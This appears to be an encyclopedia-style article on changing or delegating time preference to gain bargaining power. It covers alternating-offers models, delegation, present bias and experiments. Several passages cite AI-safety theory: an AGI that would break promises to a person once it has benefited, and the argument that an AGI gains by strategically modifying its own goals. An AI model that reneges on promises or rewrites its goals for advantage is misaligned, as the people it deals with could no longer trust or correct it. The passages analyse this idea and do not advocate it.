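# Adopting a different time preference for strategic advantage

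## What does it mean to adopt a different time preference?

Time preference is how much less an agent values a benefit because it comes later. To adopt a different time preference for strategic advantage, an agent makes itself more or less patient, or delegates a decision to someone who is already more or less patient. It does this because others will respond to the new preference in a way that benefits the agent. Most of the theory comes from economists, who developed it for bargaining and used similar reasoning about who should run a central bank. Philosophers ask a related question about whether it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Writers on artificial intelligence are also interested in such cases because they bear on whether an intelligent machine would keep its original goals.

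Economists measure time preference with a discount factor or a discount rate. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit received one period later. With a yearly δ of 0.9, $100 due in a year is worth $90 now; with a δ of 0.25, it is worth $25. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the agent. The discount rate, r, expresses the same preference as a rate per period, with δ = 1/(1 + r). A yearly δ of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent, and a δ of 0.25 to a rate of 300 percent.

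An exponential discounter applies the same discount factor δ to every period of delay, so a plan that looks best today still looks best when the date arrives. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to the present, so they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

### A seller and her delegate

A seller has something that a buyer values at 80. The buyer makes a single offer, which she can take or leave, and if she refuses she will get 60 from someone else in a year. Her yearly δ is 0.25, so the 60 is worth 0.25 × 60 = 15 to her today. She will accept 15 now. The buyer knows this and offers 15. (A seller who is exactly indifferent might refuse, but a penny more would settle it.)

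Suppose instead that, before the buyer names a price, the seller visibly hands the decision to a delegate whose δ is 0.9. The delegate values the 60 in a year at 54 today, so the delegate would turn down 53. The buyer still gains 26 by paying 54 and therefore offers 54. The delegate accepts, and the seller gets the money immediately. The delegate's patience sets the price without anyone having to wait a year, and by her own discounting the seller prefers 54 now to 15 now.

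A δ of 0.25 is low, but people do give answers that imply it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler whose respondents were on average indifferent between $15 immediately and $60 in a year. They were also indifferent between $3,000 immediately and $4,000 in a year, which implies a δ of 0.75, so a single question is a poor guide to how patient someone is.

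We can work out the buyer's offer by reasoning backward from the last move, a method called backward induction. The seller moves last, and she chooses whichever is worth more to her, the offer or waiting. The buyer can predict her response to every price, and so offers the lowest one she will accept. When a delegate responds in her place, the lowest acceptable price rises from 15 to 54, and the buyer's best offer rises with it.

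The seller could not get the same price by announcing that she will refuse anything below 54, because her threat is not credible: she would not want to carry it out when the time came. If the buyer offered 20 anyway, refusing would leave her with 60 in a year, which is worth only 15 to her now. She would therefore take the 20, and the buyer knows this. The delegate does not need to make threats, since a person with a δ of 0.9 would want to refuse 20.

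Promises can fail in the same way. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that promises a person called Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AGI would only lose by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she expects no reward and treats the AGI badly, which leaves it worse off than if it could have bound itself to keep its promise.

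The seller has a commitment, an arrangement made now that fixes or limits what one will do later, and the machine does not. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described bargaining strength as largely "the power to bind oneself". In his best-known example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000. The buyer can "make it true" by placing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and he only needs to show the seller the bet. A new time preference differs from the bet in that it changes what the person deciding wants, rather than making it expensive to give way.

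### Why choose a preference when any action is open?

Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing one's preferences, because others respond to the change itself. This is their answer to a riddle about artificial agents that also applies to the seller. If patient behaviour earns more even by impatient standards, why couldn't she behave patiently and leave her preferences alone?

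Timing explains the seller's case. She would earn 54 if she followed a policy of refusing anything lower. She can resolve to do this in advance, but she has to carry it out after the buyer makes an offer, when refusing 20 gains her nothing. The buyer bases the price on what she will do then. The seller appoints the delegate earlier, before the price is set.

If the buyer's offer were fixed, the new preference would never help her and might hurt her. The delegate would refuse an offer of 30, for example, and leave her with something she values at 15. She and the delegate would give the same answer to any offer below 15 or above 54. All of the gain comes from the buyer's response to the new preference. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) makes the general point that when others can observe a player's preferences, those preferences directly affect the player's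 own action and indirectly affect how the opponent reacts. Choosing a different preference helps when the gain from the indirect effect exceeds the loss from the direct effect. A farmer deciding when to cut timber can't gain this way, because the trees grow at the same speed whatever the farmer's δ.

The buyer must also value the thing enough to pay the higher price. Had the buyer valued it at 40, there would have been no sale, and the seller would have waited for her 60. By her own discounting, that is worth 15, the same as she would have got without the delegate. She risks nothing here, but only because the buyer makes the only offer and would leave her nothing above her fallback anyway. A delegate who holds out too long can leave her worse off when she could otherwise expect a share of the gains from trade. This is the case in the alternating-offers model, in which two parties take turns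 proposing a division and both lose from delay.

### Two routes and one yardstick

The seller could have changed herself instead of appointing someone. Suppose she somehow raises her own δ from 0.25 to 0.9, and the buyer can see it. The offer is again 54, but she is now patient about everything else as well. Given a choice between 40 now and 50 in a year, she would once have taken the 40, since the 50 was worth only 12.5 to her. Now she values the 50 at 45 and waits. By her original discounting, this costs her 27.5, most of the 39 she gained on the sale. Frederick and colleagues note more generally that a person who discounts at one constant rate today and at another constant rate tomorrow has inconsistent preferences over time.

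Using a delegate limits the change in time preference to one decision. Schelling described two ways a principal, the party whose interests are at stake, can use a bargaining agent. The principal can give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time, or choose an agent with different incentives. His example of the second is a car insurance company, which has to maintain its reputation with future claimants, so its threat to go to court is more credible than a private motorist's. The seller's delegate, like the insurer, needs no special instructions because the delegate acts on their own preferences.

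Firms that use AI models to negotiate can set a model's discount factor in its prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models bargain over supply contracts through alternating offers, with both sides told both discount factors. They gave one side's model a factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 per round, where a higher factor means more patience, and held the other side at 0.9. They then scored the results using the actual discount factor of the firm whose model they had varied. When a selling firm's own factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most on average with a prompt of 0.9, and the other two with 0.7. For buying firms with the same factor, four models did best with 0.7, three with 0.9 and two with 0.4. The model's patience therefore matters in practice, but more patience is not always better, and the other side could not adjust its own prompt in response.

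Liang and Xu measure the gain by the agent's original preferences, those held before the change, and any such case has to be judged this way. By the delegate's discounting, the sale brings no gain, because 54 now is worth exactly as much as 60 in a year. Comparing the old valuation with the new one would show a gain even when nothing had improved. A seller with no buyer in sight who became patient overnight would value her 60 at 54 instead of 15, though her prospects would be the same. Miller and colleagues apply the same test to machines, holding that a rational one should change what it wants only if it expects to do better by what it wants now.

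### Pretence, learning and the protection of goals

A seller who only acts patient has not adopted a different time preference. If the buyer believes the act, she gets her 54 and remains free to accept less. Pretending is therefore more attractive than really changing whenever it works, so the buyer has reason to suspect it. Biologists and economists who study how preferences evolve face the same problem. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) explain that an unusual preference, such as one for revenge or fairness, can bring a "commitment advantage" when opponents can observe it. Mimics who signal the preference without having it can then get the benefit without the disadvantages. One advantage of a real change, as Schelling pointed out, is that it is easier to prove something true than something false.

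Learning something new is also different from changing a time preference. Suppose the seller discovers that her other customer will pay the 60 in a month instead of a year. With the same yearly δ of 0.25, she now values it at about 53, and she will turn down offers that she would have accepted the day before. She looks far more patient, but her time preference hasn't changed. The δ in bargaining models can also change when time preference doesn't, because it often combines several things. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a study of how coalitions form, separates pure time preference from the length of a period and from the chance that the process breaks down. Negotiators who meet weekly instead of monthly have a higher δ per round, even if their time preference is the same. A yearly δ of 0.9 falls to 0.81 if the talks have a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each year.

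Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals, the things one wants for their own sake, unchanged. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any agent has reason to maintain it, since an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Bostrom expects an agent to revise its subgoals whenever it gets new information, but his argument seems to conflict with the seller making herself patient. Her discount factor is part of how she ranks outcomes, so changing it changes what she ultimately wants, and she does this to serve her old goals. The seller who appoints a delegate keeps her goals but gives the decision to someone who will not act on them, which is close to what Bostrom's argument gives agents reason to avoid.

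Those who made the argument knew of such cases. Bostrom mentions an agent that makes keeping its word a final goal so that others will trust it. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that AI systems would preserve their utility functions, the formal statements of their goals, but made an exception for a system that adds a taste for costly revenge and shows it to an opponent as a deterrent. Omohundro counted this among a few "odd cases". Miller and colleagues, however, believe that an AGI would gain by such a change in a vast number of situations.

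## Why does the more patient bargainer get the larger share?

The seller in the opening example could only accept or refuse, so the buyer could offer her only what waiting was worth to her. But bargainers can usually make counteroffers. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard analysis of this situation, the alternating-offers model, in 1982, building on earlier work by Ingolf Ståhl. In the model's simplest form, the split depends only on how patient the two parties are and who makes the first offer.

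Suppose Ann and Ben have a dollar to divide. Ann proposes a split. If Ben accepts, they take their shares at once. If he refuses, he proposes a split in the next period. They keep alternating this way, with no deadline, and get nothing until they agree. Ann's discount factor per period is δ₁ and Ben's is δ₂, and each knows both.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing their own strategy alone. Any split can be an equilibrium. For example, if Ann plans to hold out for 95 cents and Ben for 5, neither gains by changing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow Schelling in doubting that people can really commit themselves to such plans, and therefore count only credible threats. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy must be the best one from every point in the game,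 including points the players never reach. Ann's plan fails this test if her δ is 0.9, because she would rather take 94 cents now than 95 a period later.

### Two indifference conditions

Let x be the share Ann keeps when she proposes, and y the share Ben keeps when he proposes. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he gets y one period later, which is worth δ₂y to him now. He would refuse anything less, and Ann has no reason to offer more, so she leaves him indifferent:

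1 − x = δ₂y

When Ben proposes, he leaves Ann indifferent in the same way:

1 − y = δ₁x

The second equation gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Substituting this into the first gives 1 − x = δ₂ − δ₁δ₂x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, Ann gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. She gets slightly more than half because Ben would have to wait a period to make his own proposal. If her discount factor rises to 0.99 while his stays at 0.9, she gets 0.1/0.109, or about 0.92. She would still get about 0.91 if Ben made the first offer, so her patience matters much more here than moving first.

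The change is large because each party's alternative to a deal now is a deal with the same person later. Ben knows that if he refuses, Ann will turn down any counter-offer below about 91 cents, since she can wait one more period for 92. That would leave him 9 cents next period, so he accepts 8 now. Because Ann's patience lets her hold out for more when Ben makes an offer, Ben has less to gain by refusing hers.

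Ben accepts immediately, so Ann never has to wait. Even with her earlier δ of 0.9, she would prefer 92 cents now to 53 cents now. Binmore and colleagues state the general result as "it always pays to be more patient".

These strategies form an equilibrium, and Binmore and colleagues use an argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton to show that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a different split. Let m be the worst share Ann can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes, and M the best share Ben can get when he proposes. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he can get at most M a period later, so he will accept anything above δ₂M. Ann can therefore get at least 1 − δ₂M. When Ben proposes, Ann can refuse and be sure of m a period later, so M is at most 1 − δ₁m. Combining these gives m ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m), which rearranges to m ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂) = x. Exchanging "best" and "worst"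 in the argument shows that Ann's best share is at most x, so she gets exactly x in every subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes.

### What happens when offers come quickly

Ann's advantage from going first depends on how long Ben must wait to reply. Suppose the time between offers is τ years, and write each discount factor as e^(−rτ), where r is a continuously compounded yearly rate. When τ is small, this is close to 1 − rτ. The top of the formula is then about r₂τ and the bottom about (r₁ + r₂)τ. The τ cancels, and as the gap between offers shrinks to nothing, Ann's share approaches

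r₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

If Ann's discount rate is 5 percent and Ben's is 15 percent, Ann gets three quarters of the gains, whoever makes the first offer. If their rates are equal, each gets half. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so rates of 1 and 3 percent also give Ann three quarters. If someone with the yearly δ of 0.25 from the first section bargained this way with someone whose δ was 0.9, their continuous rates would be about 139 and 10.5 percent, and the less patient person would get 7 percent of the gains. If that person raised their δ to 0.9, they would get half.

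The model has a weakness when offers are minutes apart and waiting for the next one barely reduces the dollar's value. Binmore and colleagues show that if Ann and Ben can only divide the dollar into whole cents, and both have the same δ above 0.99 per period, any division can be an equilibrium. Waiting a period then costs less than giving up a cent, so a threat to hold out for the last cent becomes credible. They think the original result is still useful because they expect people usually distinguish sums of money more finely than they distinguish discount factors.

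### How far the result depends on the rules

The formula assumes that delay reduces the value of a share by a constant proportion. If each period of delay costs a fixed amount instead, the party with the lower cost does even better. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a dollar, and each period of delay costs Ann one cent and Ben two. Binmore and colleagues report that Ann, proposing first, takes the whole dollar. If her cost is two cents and his is one, she still proposes first but gets only one cent. If their costs are equal, there are many equilibria, some of which involve delay.

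Alternatives outside the negotiation can also make patience irrelevant. With both discount factors at 0.9 and Ann proposing first, Ben gets 47 cents. An outside deal worth 30 cents would not change his share, because he would never want to leave for it. If the outside deal were worth 60 cents, it would determine his share, and he would get exactly 60. The seller's patience mattered in the opening example because her alternative was a year away, so its present value depended on her δ.

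The patient party's advantage also depends on what the parties may propose. In Rubinstein's game, they can offer any division. *Walrasian Bargaining* analyses a trading model with more restrictive rules and finds that, as the parties become very patient, the outcome approaches that of an ordinary competitive market, regardless of which of them is more patient. The alternating-offers result does not, however, require people to reason through every future round. Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, reaches the same division in a model where bargaining conventions evolve in a population and each party's discount factor acts as a weight in its favour.

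Outside the model, patience is only one reason why delay hurts some people less than others. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, points out that a union can make waiting easier by building up a strike fund, and a firm by building up stocks. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union. Such reserves strengthen a bargainer without changing anyone's time preference, but they cost money to build, which has to be weighed against the better deal they bring. Muthoo also argues that poverty makes people impatient, so the long-term unemployed may accept almost any wage.

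So far Ann and Ben have known each other's discount factors. In Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences* (1985), the second player is either patient or impatient, and the first player knows only how likely each type is. The equilibrium depends on this initial belief. If Ann thinks Ben is probably patient, she has good reason to make an offer that a patient person would accept. An impatient Ben can accept the same offer, so he benefits from being thought patient.

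Even a small chance that a player is stubborn can strengthen this effect. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) adds to a similar game the possibility that a player never moves from their opening demand. The player who doesn't know how patient her opponent is then gets almost exactly what she would get if she knew the opponent was the more patient type. An impatient opponent would therefore gain little by actually becoming patient, because her uncertainty already gets them nearly the same terms.

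### Bargaining with present bias

All of these results use exponential discounting. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the usual model of present bias, a person multiplies every future payoff by δ for each period of delay, and then once by an extra factor β, which is below 1. Someone with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.95 values a dollar next period at 76 cents, and a dollar the period after that at about 72 cents.

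*Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2018) showed that the alternating-offers game still has just one equilibrium, with immediate agreement, when both parties have weak present bias. This means that a one-period delay starting now reduces a reward's value by at least as large a proportion as a one-period delay starting later. Exponential discounters also meet this condition.

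The formula for the shares also still holds, with each δ replaced by the discount factor for a single period starting now. A person answering an offer compares a share now with a share one period later, so attitudes to longer delays don't affect the shares. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a δ of 0.95 and Ben also has a β of 0.8. His factor for the next period is 0.76, and Ann's share as first proposer is 0.86 rather than the 0.51 she would get without his present bias. Even if Ben's δ rose to 1, she would still get 0.83. To bargain better, he needs to become more patient about the next period, since more patience about distant dates will hardly help him. In *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, an early version of the same research, Kodritsch (2012) warns economists against predicting bargains from discount factors estimated from choices about longer delays.

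Some people have the opposite pattern and mind a delay more when it starts a little later. Bargaining can then have more than one equilibrium, and Kodritsch gives an extreme example. Od and Eve divide a dollar, and Od makes the first offer. His discount factor is 10/11 per round. Eve's is 0.99 for a delay of one round, but she places no value on anything two or more rounds away. In the usual equilibrium, Od offers her 90 cents. In another, he demands the whole dollar and she agrees.

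Eve agrees in round 1 because she expects that if she refuses, she will wait until round 3 to settle. In round 2, any demand short of the whole dollar would lead Od to expect everything in round 3, so he would insist on at least 10/11 of the dollar and leave her 9 cents or less. If she demands the whole dollar, he will refuse and they will settle in round 3 with 90 cents for her. By round 2 those 90 cents will be only one round away, so she will choose to wait for them. In round 1, however, they are two rounds away and worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing by refusing, and her patience in round 2 harms her by her round 1 standards.

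Nobody has preferences quite like Eve's, but Kodritsch cites experiments in which most participants showed a milder form of the pattern when choosing between single payments. He thought it was too early to say how reliable those findings were. When bargainers have such preferences, Schweighofer-Kodritsch finds equilibria in which they make gradually better offers and agree only after a delay.

Present bias can also produce several equilibria when people bargain over a continuing stream of payments, such as a wage. In *Self-control and bargaining*, Lu (2016) studied quasi-hyperbolic discounters who know about their own bias. If their strategies can't depend on past offers, a small advantage in self-control can bring a large advantage in payoff. If strategies can depend on past offers, there may be many equilibria, including some with delay, and that large advantage is the best result the person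 with more self-control can get. In a companion paper, Lu used a different model of self-control, in which people also care about how much effort self-control will take later. In that model, the first proposer has only one possible payoff and agreement is immediate, so the predictions depend on how self-control works as well as on how much of it people have.

Lu also finds that a person can benefit from being naive about their own present bias. Someone who wrongly expects to be patient next period overestimates what they could get by refusing today, so an opponent who understands this has to offer them more, as they would to someone who really was patient. Akin (2005) similarly found that when a naive person bargains with an exponential discounter, the two agree immediately, and the more naive the person is, the larger their share. But if naive people can learn about their bias as they bargain,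 there is no agreement until a critical date, and the delay may be wasteful.

### Evidence from experiments and markets

Testing the theory is difficult because researchers cannot easily give people new time preferences. Most experiments instead imitate impatience by shrinking the sum of money after each refusal. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, 2007) did this with unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. But participants in such experiments all receive their money at the end of the session, so nobody has to wait for it.

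In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had 348 students at the University of California, Irvine bargain over $50 by making alternating offers. Each student played ten games, each against a randomly drawn opponent. All the bargaining took place in one session, but every refusal postponed a player's eventual payment by either a week or a month. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both players what they were. People normally value a payment less when it is delayed by a month than by a week, so the players with weekly delays were in effect more patient, even though the two groups were otherwise alike. After each refusal, there was a 25 percent chance that the game would end with nothing for either player.

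The researchers ran three treatments. The first matched weekly with monthly bargainers. The second did the same but added a week's wait to everyone's payment, even if they agreed immediately. The third matched two weekly bargainers and added the week's wait for only one of them. The table gives the average share that people demanded when they made the first proposal.

| Treatment | First proposer | All ten games | Last five games |
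|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | Weekly | 54.1% | 54.7% |
| | Monthly | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| Weekly against monthly, extra week for both | Weekly | 53.2% | 53.5% |
| | Monthly | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| Weekly against weekly, extra week for one | With extra week | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| | Without extra week | 51.9% | 51.9% |

In the first treatment, weekly bargainers demanded significantly more than monthly ones, as the theory predicts. They also demanded more from their monthly opponents than weekly bargainers in the third treatment demanded from opponents with the extra week. When everyone had to wait an extra week, weekly bargainers no longer demanded significantly more overall, although they did among people who asked for more than half. Standard exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting predict an advantage for weekly bargainers in this treatment, so the result is some evidence against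 both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra week may have made the difference between the two sides less noticeable.

The third treatment separates exponential discounting from present bias. For an exponential discounter, delaying every possible payment by a week changes nothing. The delay strengthens a present-biased person's position, because refusing an offer no longer means giving up money today. People whose payments were delayed by a week demanded significantly more. Fairness could explain part of this, since an equal split is not quite equal if one person gets the money a week later. Kim and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, because few of the people who would be paid sooner offered their opponents more than half. They also suggest that a present-biased person might get a better deal by publicly agreeing, before the bargaining starts, to postpone any payment. They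 leave this for future research, since nobody in their experiment had that choice.

Average effects were below 3.5 percent of the sum, and about half of all first proposals were equal splits. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effects to the appeal of equal splits. The chance of termination probably also matters. As a rough calculation, suppose people have a δ of 0.99 per week and so about 0.96 per month. Without the termination risk, the formula gives a weekly bargainer about 80 percent when proposing first, and a monthly bargainer about 20 percent when proposing first. A 25 percent risk of getting nothing lowers the two factors to about 0.74 and 0.72, and the predicted shares become 60 and 55 percent. The experiment was therefore unlikely to produce a difference like that between 0.53 and 0.92, even among perfectly selfish people. Heggedal and McKay (2024), in *Discounting in finite-time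 bargaining experiments*, replaced the risk with a fixed deadline of two or three rounds, and Kim and colleagues report that the findings on time preference matched their own.

Paola Manzini reached a very different conclusion in 2001, in the only other controlled experiment in which refusing an offer actually delayed payment. As Kim and colleagues describe it, Manzini first measured people's discount factors and then had them play a two-round game. They received the money the next day if they agreed in the first round, and a month later if they agreed in the second. First proposers learned their opponent's measured discount factor, but their offers were almost unrelated to it. Manzini concluded that bargaining completely distracts people from considerations of time.

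The two experiments can be reconciled, because Manzini's participants had to work out what an estimated number meant for their opponent's behaviour, while those in the later experiment could see that one side would wait weeks and the other months. Estimates of individual discount factors are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues measured some of their participants' time preferences after the games. The more patient people had tended to demand more, but the correlations were weak and mostly not significant. Their opponents knew about the payment delays but not about these preferences. This suggests that becoming more patient helps little in bargaining unless the other side notices and understands what it means.

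Evidence from real markets is thin. Kim and colleagues cite two studies, *Pirates of the Mediterranean* by Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) and Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis's (2020) analysis of millions of online negotiations, but call this evidence indirect and at best weakly favourable to the theory. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) used data from millions of eBay negotiations and found that the longer a buyer or seller took to reply, the less likely the other side was to make a counter-offer. People reply slowly for many reasons besides patience, so this does not show whether patient traders get better prices, but it does suggest that making the other side wait is a risky way to appear patient.

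## When does it pay to send a more patient negotiator?

Suppose Ann and Ben both discount the future at 10 percent a year, so each gets half when they bargain over a dollar with rapid offers. Now suppose each publicly hires a delegate from a pool of people whose discount rates run from 2 to 20 percent. The delegates then bargain by alternating offers, and Ann and Ben can't step in. Each delegate is paid a small percentage of whatever they win, on the day they win it. This gives them a reason to want a large share but doesn't change how they weigh a share now against a share later.

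If only Ann hires a delegate, and she picks one who loses 2 percent a year by waiting while Ben loses 10 percent, the share formula gives her 10/(2 + 10), or about 83 percent of the dollar.

### What borrowed patience costs

Ann pays nothing for this patience as long as the two sides agree immediately, because she gets her 83 cents today.

If there is a delay, Ann and her delegate will disagree. Suppose Ben offers 80 cents now, and another year of talks would bring 83. The delegate would wait, because at a 2 percent rate the later sum is worth almost 82 cents today. It is worth only 75 to Ann, so she would rather take the 80. Even so, she would do worse than by taking half at the start only if she had to wait more than five years for the 83 cents. If her own rate were 50 percent, she would gain more from sending the delegate, since she would get only 17 cents by herself, but each year of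 delay would cut the value to her of what the delegate won by 39 percent.

Delay is likely when one side has private information. In Liang and Xu's experiment with language models, buyers knew how strong demand was and sellers did not. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, against 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and the delay lost 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains, depending on the discount factors. The discount factors in the prompts accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the experimental design could explain, but a principal's loss from delay depends on their own discount rate. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, and software that exchanges offers within minutes would lose much less.

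Private information can also prevent a deal altogether. Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, study a seller who sets a minimum price before anyone knows how much the buyer will pay, and gives the delegate a commission on any amount above it. They compare this to car dealerships, where salespeople earn commission on the amount above the invoice price even though the dealer's real cost is lower. In one numerical example, the delegate fails to make a deal 39 percent of the time, losing 16 percent of the total gains from trade. The seller still expects over 65 percent more than she would without using the contract strategically. A patient delegate with no minimum price would avoid these failures in their model, because the delegate learns the buyer's valuation before bargaining begins, and one who can get 83 percent of a large gain can get the same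 share of a small one.

Ann must also pay the delegate, and the form of that pay can make the delegate less patient than she wants. Lazear (2015), in *The Impatient Salesperson and the Delegation of Pricing Authority*, points out that an owner who fails to sell something still has it, while the sales agent gets nothing. Agents therefore prefer a lower price than the owner does, and owners are reluctant to let them set prices even when the agents know the market better. Lazear predicts that agents with this authority are more likely to receive a salary than a commission. Someone who is patient about their own savings may therefore negotiate impatiently if their pay depends on a quick sale.

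### When both sides can choose

Ben can also hire a delegate. Ann's share rises as her delegate's discount rate falls, no matter who bargains for Ben, so she should choose the most patient delegate available. The same is true for Ben. If both can hire someone with a 2 percent discount rate, they each get half, as they would have without delegates.

Both end up worse off with a fee. The table shows how many cents Ann and Ben each keep if a delegate at 2 percent costs 5 cents.

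| | Ben bargains himself | Ben hires a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bargains herself | Ann 50, Ben 50 | Ann 17, Ben 78 |
| Ann hires a delegate | Ann 78, Ben 17 | Ann 45, Ben 45 |

Ann and Ben each do better by hiring, whatever the other does, so both hire and each ends up with 45 cents instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it persists for any fee below 33 cents. Both would benefit from an agreement to bargain in person.

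The result no longer depends on the principals' own discount rates. Suppose Ann's rate is 15 percent and Ben's is 5 percent. She would get a quarter of the dollar if they bargained in person, but she gets half if both can hire from the same pool. Equal access to delegates therefore helps the less patient principal and harms the more patient one. If access is unequal, the party who can hire the more patient delegate gains. If the most patient delegate Ann can hire has a rate of 4 percent and Ben's has a rate of 1 percent, she gets a fifth, unless her own rate is below 4 percent and she bargains in person.

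This solution works only if there is a most patient delegate to hire. If Ann can hire a delegate with any discount rate above zero, she has no best choice, because one with half that rate would always get her more. Suppose both delegates have a rate of 0.2 percent. Ann could raise her share from a half to two thirds by switching to a delegate at 0.1 percent. Ben could then switch to one at 0.05 percent and take two thirds himself, and so on without end. A delegate with a rate of zero would win the whole dollar from anyone with a positive rate. But if both rates were zero, neither delegate would lose anything by waiting, and the theory would no longer predict a single division.

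In practice, other reasons to settle would limit this race. For example, a 10 percent chance per year that the talks collapse adds about 10 percentage points to each negotiator's effective discount rate. With this risk, if both delegates start at 0.2 percent, Ann's switch to a delegate at 0.1 percent would raise her share only from 50 to 50.2 percent. If Ben bargained for himself at 10 percent, Ann's original choice of a delegate at 2 percent would get her 62.5 percent instead of 83.

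### Borrowing traits other than patience

Most research on strategic delegation in bargaining is about traits other than patience. Schelling was interested in anything that visibly prevents a negotiator from conceding. For example, union officials might stir up their members so much before wage talks that the officials would lose their positions if they accepted less than $2. Management then knows that the officials cannot settle for less. Schelling discussed delegation again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), also without a formal model.

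Schelling warned that such commitments can end in stalemate. If neither Ann's delegate nor Ben's can accept less than 60 cents, there is no deal. Patience is safer in this respect, because a patient delegate will accept half from an equally patient opponent.

In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analysed what happens when bargainers misrepresent their attitude to risk. They used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility. A risk-averse person values the first part of a good more than the rest, so the product is largest when that person gets a smaller share. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) summarises and extends their result. In an example from the paper, a risk-averse party who bargains honestly with a risk-neutral one gets a third of the goods. But if people can claim to be either risk-averse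 or risk-neutral, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims, and they divide the goods equally.

These conclusions also apply to patience because, as offers come faster, the alternating-offers outcome approaches a version of the Nash solution that gives more weight to the more patient party's gain. A change in patience alters the weights, while a change in attitude to risk alters the utilities. In both cases, each party adopts the most extreme preference it can. If both face the same limit, they split the gains equally, which benefits the party that would have received less by bargaining honestly.

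The two cases differ when there is no limit. If Gómez also lets the parties claim to like risk, many divisions become possible equilibria. In the example, the risk-averse party can end up with anything from a quarter to a half. If the claims are incompatible, a coin toss decides who gets everything, so a party who can commit first can choose their favorite division among those the other prefers to the toss. However, if there is no limit on how patient a delegate can be, it is better to choose second, because the second party can always find a delegate more patient than the first party's.

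When people bargain over several goods, they can misrepresent their tastes as well as their attitude to risk. Sobel (1981) showed in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that one possible result is the allocation they would reach by trading in a competitive market with equal incomes. The parties then have equal purchasing power, and each can still get more of what they like.

*Have your lawyer call my lawyer* (Jones, 1989) examines principals who appoint negotiators with tastes different from their own. In the main case, both sides do this unless their tastes are identical. One side may gain at the other's expense, but often both lose. According to *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998), the delegates in this model divide two goods, and the principals can never both gain compared with bargaining in person. That conclusion holds for patience too. But with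 several goods, distorted tastes can lead to a division that is inefficient by the principals' own standards. A dollar cannot be divided inefficiently in this way, so Ann and Ben can both lose only through fees, delay or a failure to agree.

Two papers by the economist Dallas Burtraw returned to Crawford and Varian's approach. According to Segendorff, *Strategic delegation in bargaining* (1993) allowed a broader class of utility functions and found multiple equilibria. *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993) then assumed that principals cannot communicate their instructions perfectly. This left a single equilibrium, in which the delegates sometimes fail to agree and must go to arbitration or something similar. The attitude to risk still affected the outcome, but less than before. If Ann made the equivalent mistake with patience, by misjudging how patient her delegate is, she would get a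 different share from the one she expected, but the talks would stall only if the delegates also misjudged each other.

Segendorff's own model is about how much a delegate values what the two sides are negotiating over. Two nations send delegates to bargain over how much each will contribute to a shared benefit, such as lower carbon emissions, instead of spending on things that benefit only itself. When each nation would set its own contribution if the talks failed, both do at least as well as they would without negotiating, but at least one does worse than if both had bargained directly.

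Suppose instead that each delegate also sets their own nation's contribution if talks break down. Each principal then gains by sending someone who cares less about the shared benefit than she does, because the other side would lose more from a breakdown. When both principals do this, their delegates agree on lower contributions than the principals would have agreed on themselves, and the principals may even end up worse off than if no one had negotiated. Ann's delegate has no comparable threat, because both sides get nothing until they agree. If the delegate controlled an outside alternative, Ann would have to consider how the delegate would use it as well as how long the delegate would wait.

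### Unions that send their senior members

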